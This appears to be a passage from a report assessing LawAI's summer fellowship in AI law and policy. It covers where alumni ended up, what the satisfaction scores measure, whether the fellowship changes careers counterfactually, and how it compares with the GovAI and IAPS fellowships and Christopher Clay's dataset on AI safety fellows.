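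Law reviews publish slowly. Bradley's articles came out in 2022 and 2023, one and two years after his fellowship. That delay matters little for an article on electoral districts, but one about a pending AI bill could be out of date before it appears. A fellow with a timely argument is better off publishing a short version first. Julius Hattingh, a 2025 fellow, had an article on AI transparency rules and trade secrets that year in *Lawfare*, an online publication on law and national security. LawAI doesn't say whether he wrote it as his fellowship project.

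Fellows who work remotely can also become isolated. One 2021 fellow praised the staff but wanted more community-building among the fellows. LawAI now bases the US and EU tracks in its offices partly for this reason, and says that much of the US fellowship's value comes from being embedded in the team and in Washington's policy community. If that is right, Legal Frontiers fellows who stay at home miss a good deal. They can ask to work from Washington or Cambridge, and LawAI will pay for their travel to its 2027 workshop on law-following AI. Those who stay at home would benefit from using the Convening Week to find two or three people willing to read their drafts for the rest of the summer.

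## Where former fellows go and what the record shows

LawAI describes the summer fellowship as one of the most competitive ways into AI law and policy, and says that former fellows have gone on to public bodies, AI companies, universities and think tanks. It hasn't published outcomes for any whole cohort. The closest record is a selection of updates in the programme history that the Legal Priorities Project (LPP) published in 2023, covering three of the six fellows from 2020 and six of the fifteen from 2021. LPP reports full-time jobs for two of those nine, both at LPP itself.

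The table covers eight former fellows whose later work is public.

| Destination | Fellow | Round | Before | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LawAI | Matthijs Maas | 2021 | – | LPP researcher, now senior research fellow |
| LawAI | Alexandra Jumper | US track, probably 2025 | State Department lawyer | Research Scholar |
| LawAI | Madalina Nicolai | EU track, probably 2025 | Winter fellow at an AI think tank | Research Scholar |
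| Think tank | José Villalobos | 2021 | – | LPP researcher, now at the Future of Life Institute |
| University | Henry Thompson | Legal Frontiers, 2025 | Assistant professor of economics | Same post |
| University | Cecil Abungu | 2020 | – | LPP affiliate, now a PhD student at Cambridge |
| University | Colin Bradley | 2021 | – | Articles in two leading law reviews |
| Government | Alasdair Phillips-Robins | 2020 | – | Adviser to the US Commerce Secretary, then a think-tank fellow |

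### LawAI's own staff

Half of these people went to work for LawAI, two of them when it was still called LPP. Maas is the clearest case of the fellowship leading to a lasting career in the field. He spent part of summer 2021 writing a series of articles about strategy for governing transformative AI, then joined the staff. He was still there when LawAI wrote its 2025 report, and by then he had a book on global AI governance with Oxford University Press.

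Jumper and Nicolai joined more recently. LawAI lists their tracks but not the years they were fellows. The most likely year is 2025, the first summer with a separate call for each track. Both became Research Scholars, a staff position that lasts longer than the fellowship. LawAI lists 11 people with that title or its senior version, at least two of whom had been summer fellows.

Both already had professional experience. Jumper had a Harvard law degree, had clerked for two federal judges and had practised at a litigation firm and the State Department. Nicolai had worked on EU digital policy in Brussels before her winter fellowship at an AI think tank, which could just as fairly count her among its successes.

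LawAI's 2025 report features three alumni. Jumper and Nicolai work for LawAI, and Thompson already had his university post when he started the fellowship. None of the three moved from the fellowship to a new employer outside LawAI.

### Think tanks and universities

Villalobos did make such a move, but indirectly. He worked at LPP after his fellowship and now leads on multilateral governance at the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from AI and other powerful technologies. His career suggests that a staff post at the host can lead to a job elsewhere, so being hired by LawAI looks like a somewhat better outcome than it would if everyone stayed.

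The university cases are mixed. Thompson's fellowship may have influenced what he writes about, but he didn't need it to become a professor. Abungu became an LPP affiliate after his 2020 fellowship and won grants for further work, including organising a fellowship for exceptional students in Africa. He is now a doctoral student at Cambridge. Articles like Bradley's two help people get jobs at law schools, but LPP's account of him ends with them, and neither is about AI. LawAI also lists Kevin Frazier, the former fellow who developed the open-source syllabus, as AI Innovation and Law Fellow at the University of Texas School of Law.

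### Government

LawAI names three government employers of former fellows in its calls for summer 2027. The US call mentions the Department of Commerce, and the EU call mentions the European AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. The Legal Frontiers call mentions both, plus the UK AI Security Institute. LawAI doesn't name the fellows it is referring to, and its claims would be true even if only one had gone to each employer.

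Alasdair Phillips-Robins fits the claim about the Commerce Department. He was a senior policy adviser to Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo from 2023 to 2025 and covered AI, semiconductors and export controls, according to the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace's page *Alasdair Phillips-Robins*. He then became a fellow at Carnegie, a foreign policy think tank, and has since left.

It's hard to say how much the fellowship contributed. He joined Commerce about three years after it, with a Yale law degree and a federal appeals court clerkship, and many people with that background get good government jobs. His Carnegie biography includes a 2015–16 fellowship at Rice University but not the one at LPP. The omission is only weak evidence that the LPP fellowship mattered little, because people shorten their biographies for many reasons. LPP also reports that he kept thinking about the US government's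 role in reducing catastrophic risks and that he won its 2022 writing competition, in which entries were anonymous and LPP's staff didn't judge. His interest in the subject therefore lasted, though the fellowship may not have started it.

LawAI's record looks strongest at the European AI Office, but most of the recruits it reports there were Research Scholars rather than summer fellows. According to LawAI, two former Research Scholars started work there in 2025, and two more had accepted offers for 2026. Only one former summer fellow was due to join, also in 2026. The fellowship's total could be slightly higher, because some people, such as Jumper and Nicolai, were summer fellows first and Research Scholars later. LawAI doesn't say whether any of the four scholars had also been summer fellows.

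The claim about the UK AI Security Institute has the least supporting detail of the three. LawAI also makes it in the 2025 report, using the institute's former name, but gives no number, date or job title in either place.

### What LawAI offers afterwards

LawAI says the programme can be a "stepping stone" to a full-time job there. The EU and US calls also mention grants for further work, invitations to events and new projects, but only as opportunities "to explore". LawAI doesn't say how large the grants are or how many fellows have received one. A candidate who would need money in September to continue a project may want to ask about grants at the last interview.

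Aspiring law professors in the US often spend a year or more in a temporary university post, such as a visiting assistant professorship, while they write the articles that law schools will judge them on. In 2026 LawAI advertised an alternative that could follow the summer fellowship. The Law & AI Academic Fellowship pays $130,000 a year for two years and may be extended for a third. Academic fellows spend most of their time writing for law journals and don't have to teach. LawAI gives them mock interviews, comments on their job applications, and a mentor from among its affiliated academics.

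A hiring committee might wonder whether a think tank steered a former fellow's research, and LawAI has tried to address this in the fellowship's terms. It selects fellows partly for their research interests, but fellows then choose their own questions, reach their own conclusions, publish without needing LawAI's approval, and can refuse consulting work. Funders have no say in the research or in who is selected.

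The first round closed on 31 July 2026, and LawAI may let people start as late as September 2027, so it will be years before anyone knows whether these fellows become professors. The advert gives former summer fellows no priority. LawAI asks for strong law school results and a clear understanding of legal scholarship, and a summer fellow could demonstrate the latter with a good finished article. Academic fellows may also take on LawAI's seasonal fellows as research assistants, so a future summer fellow could see up close how a candidate prepares for the academic job market.

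### What the satisfaction scores measure

Fellows seem to enjoy the programme a great deal. The Legal Priorities Project (LPP) reports that in 2020 they rated their enjoyment at 6.8 on a scale from 1 to 7, and their willingness to recommend it to an interested peer at 7. At most six fellows answered, in whole numbers, so one must have rated their enjoyment a 6 and the rest a 7. In 2021 LPP asked instead whether fellows were glad they had taken part, and the average was 4.5 on a scale from 1 to 5. For the EU track in 2025, LawAI reports an average of 9.6 for likelihood to recommend, presumably out of 10, though it doesn't state the scale. It gives no score for the US or Legal Frontiers tracks.

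These numbers can't show whether the fellowship has got better or worse, because the questions changed along with the scales. They also show very little about careers, because LPP collected its answers right after the fellowship, before most fellows could have changed jobs. A fellow can enjoy a summer in Cambridge, recommend it to friends and still go back to tax law. LawAI quotes a 2025 US fellow who called the in-person week one of the best weeks of their life. That is a good reason to go, but a funder can't tell from it where the fellow works now.

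Four months after its 2022 Summer Institute, which was separate from the fellowship, LPP asked participants what good outcomes they could trace to the event. One had turned down a job at a corporate law firm and was looking for policy work instead. LPP's programme history has no comparable follow-up for the summer fellowship.

### Would they have got there anyway?

A talent pipeline is a programme meant to move people into a field's jobs. It works to the extent that they wouldn't have got there, or not as soon, without it, and a list of successful alumni isn't enough to measure that. Suppose ten people finish a fellowship and six of them work in AI law a year later. If five of the six would have found such jobs anyway, the counterfactual effect (the difference the fellowship made) is one extra person in the field. If none of them would have, it is six.

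The careers of LawAI's named alumni also can't show how much the fellowship helped them. LawAI chose which alumni to name, and organisations naturally name people who did well. Several were also strong candidates for good jobs before they arrived, which is presumably why they got in. A programme that picked a few people out of thousands would have impressive alumni even if it taught them nothing.

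When LawAI hires a former fellow, it may be changing who holds a job more than how many lawyers work on AI, because it has been hiring quickly and would have filled most of its new posts anyway. It probably makes better hires this way, since working with someone for ten weeks reveals more than an interview. But much of that benefit goes to LawAI, and a funder who wants more lawyers in government should count it separately.

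The best reply is that specialist mentoring and contacts plausibly speed up a move, even for people who would have made it eventually. AI law is a small field, and a litigator who wants to enter it may not know anyone who can say which questions matter, which employers are hiring or whether a draft is any good. A fellow in Cambridge gets access to people who can. For example, LawAI's director, Winter, advised the European AI Office on the safety and security chapter of its code of practice for general-purpose models, so he should have a good idea of what the office needs from its lawyers.

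Fellows' own accounts support this. One 2021 fellow told LPP that they used to feel bound to the field of their PhD and now saw other exciting career paths. Another felt comfortable approaching existential risk researchers for ideas and collaborations. Fellows that year rated individual calls with LPP's researchers 1.63 and calls with other fellows 1.55, on a scale where 2 meant very valuable and −1 meant harmful. Amal Sethi of the University of Hamburg, a 2021 fellow, later organised a conference on law and longtermism with LPP, which says his fellowship inspired the conference. Julius Hattingh, a 2025 Legal Frontiers fellow, told LawAI he was "quite confident this has changed my career trajectory".

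LawAI and LPP chose which comments to print, and most of them describe intentions, but they are specific enough to take seriously. The fellowship seems quite likely to help people move into AI law and policy some months sooner. It's much harder to believe that people like Jumper and Phillips-Robins had no other way in.

LawAI could test this by tracking the finalists it narrowly rejected. If 60% of fellows and 50% of those rejected finalists worked in AI law two years later, the fellowship probably raised the share by about ten percentage points. Some of the rejected finalists would have gone to GovAI or IAPS instead, so the comparison would measure what LawAI adds to a field that already has other fellowships, which is what a funder choosing between them needs to know.

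### Alumni results at GovAI and IAPS

GovAI has published more about its alumni than LawAI has. GovAI's *Annual Report 2024* (2025) describes its first comprehensive alumni survey, in which the average respondent estimated that the three-month fellowship had brought their career forward by a year and increased their future impact in the field by 50%. Respondents also said that the professional contacts they made through GovAI had contributed a lot to their later careers, which lends some support to the argument about contacts at LawAI.

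GovAI at least asked about the counterfactual, but its alumni had to guess how their careers would have gone without the fellowship, which is hard to do well. People who are grateful to a programme are also more likely to answer its survey, and GovAI doesn't report how many alumni responded. It also doesn't say whether "average" is a mean, which a few very enthusiastic answers could raise.

A year later GovAI was more specific, reporting that about 60% of its alumni had longer-term jobs in AI governance twelve months after finishing. Most of the others were in graduate education, temporary roles or other fields, including AI safety more broadly. GovAI wrote the report in early 2026, when none of its 81 fellows from 2025 had been out for a full year, so the 60% must describe earlier, smaller cohorts, such as the 36 fellows of 2024. It may not hold for a programme that has since more than doubled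 in size and added a base in Washington.

The 60% is a placement rate with the same problem as the hypothetical six out of ten. GovAI also lists LawAI among the employers of its recent fellows, so people can join LawAI's staff through another organisation's fellowship.

IAPS has published the names and employers of some former fellows but no placement rate. According to IAPS, former fellows have taken full-time jobs at RAND, the Future of Life Institute, the Institute for Progress and IAPS itself, and one fellow from the 2024 cohort accepted a position at GovAI. Dave Banerjee, who wrote a report on protecting AI systems from tampering, stayed on as a researcher. Sumaya Nur Adan co-founded the Center for AI Security and Access and went on to a doctorate at Oxford. These are selected examples, like LawAI's. More than half of the last IAPS cohort extended their stay, but this is hard to interpret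 because people extend when a project is going well and also when they haven't found a job.

### Clay's dataset

Christopher Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* is the only source here that covers several programmes. It analyses 647 people from nine AI safety and governance fellowships. Clay went through their LinkedIn profiles by hand and recorded which other fellowships they had done. He chose programmes he thought could lead directly to a job. The nine include GovAI and IAPS but not LawAI.

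Clay found that 72 people (11.1%) did another fellowship after the one he was studying, and 80 (12.4%) had done one before. In total, 139 people did at least one other fellowship, so 13 must have done one both before and after. Clay thought 11.1% was surprisingly high for programmes at this stage and not very efficient. A commenter replied that a fellowship amounts to funding and mentorship for a career change, and that some people need six months of it while others need three. That seems right, at least for a lawyer who has to learn both a new subject and a new kind of writing. The 11.1% figure is also probably too low, because Clay included current participants, who haven't had time to do another fellowship.

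Clay also estimated that about 80% of alumni still worked in AI safety, but this figure should carry much less weight. He used AI tools to extract the data and told a commenter that he had no formal definition of working in AI safety and was "eyeballing it a bit". His sample also leaves out everyone who didn't mention their fellowship on LinkedIn, and people who have left the field have less reason to mention it. The figure doesn't contradict GovAI's 60%, because GovAI counted only the narrower category of longer-term roles in AI governance.

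He also estimates that roughly 30 people, or 4.5%, worked at the companies building the most advanced AI but weren't explicitly on their safety teams. It's unclear whether such jobs should count as successes, since a lawyer at one of these companies might be making sure that it follows the AI Act or helping it oppose future AI laws. LawAI lists leading AI companies among its alumni's destinations but doesn't say what the alumni do there.

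These data don't support ranking the programmes. In the GovAI group, 12 of 118 people (10.2%) went on to another fellowship. Nobody in the IAPS group did, but that group has only 12 people in Clay's table and 11 in his notes. If IAPS fellows took second fellowships at the overall rate of 11.1%, a group of 12 would contain none about a quarter of the time. The IAPS group may also be incomplete, because Clay counts nine links between GovAI and IAPS, yet only four people in the IAPS group had done any other fellowship.

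Clay calls counterfactual impact the "Golden Egg" and says several people who run fellowships have told him they want to measure it. He hasn't found a way to do that with his data and has asked readers for ideas.
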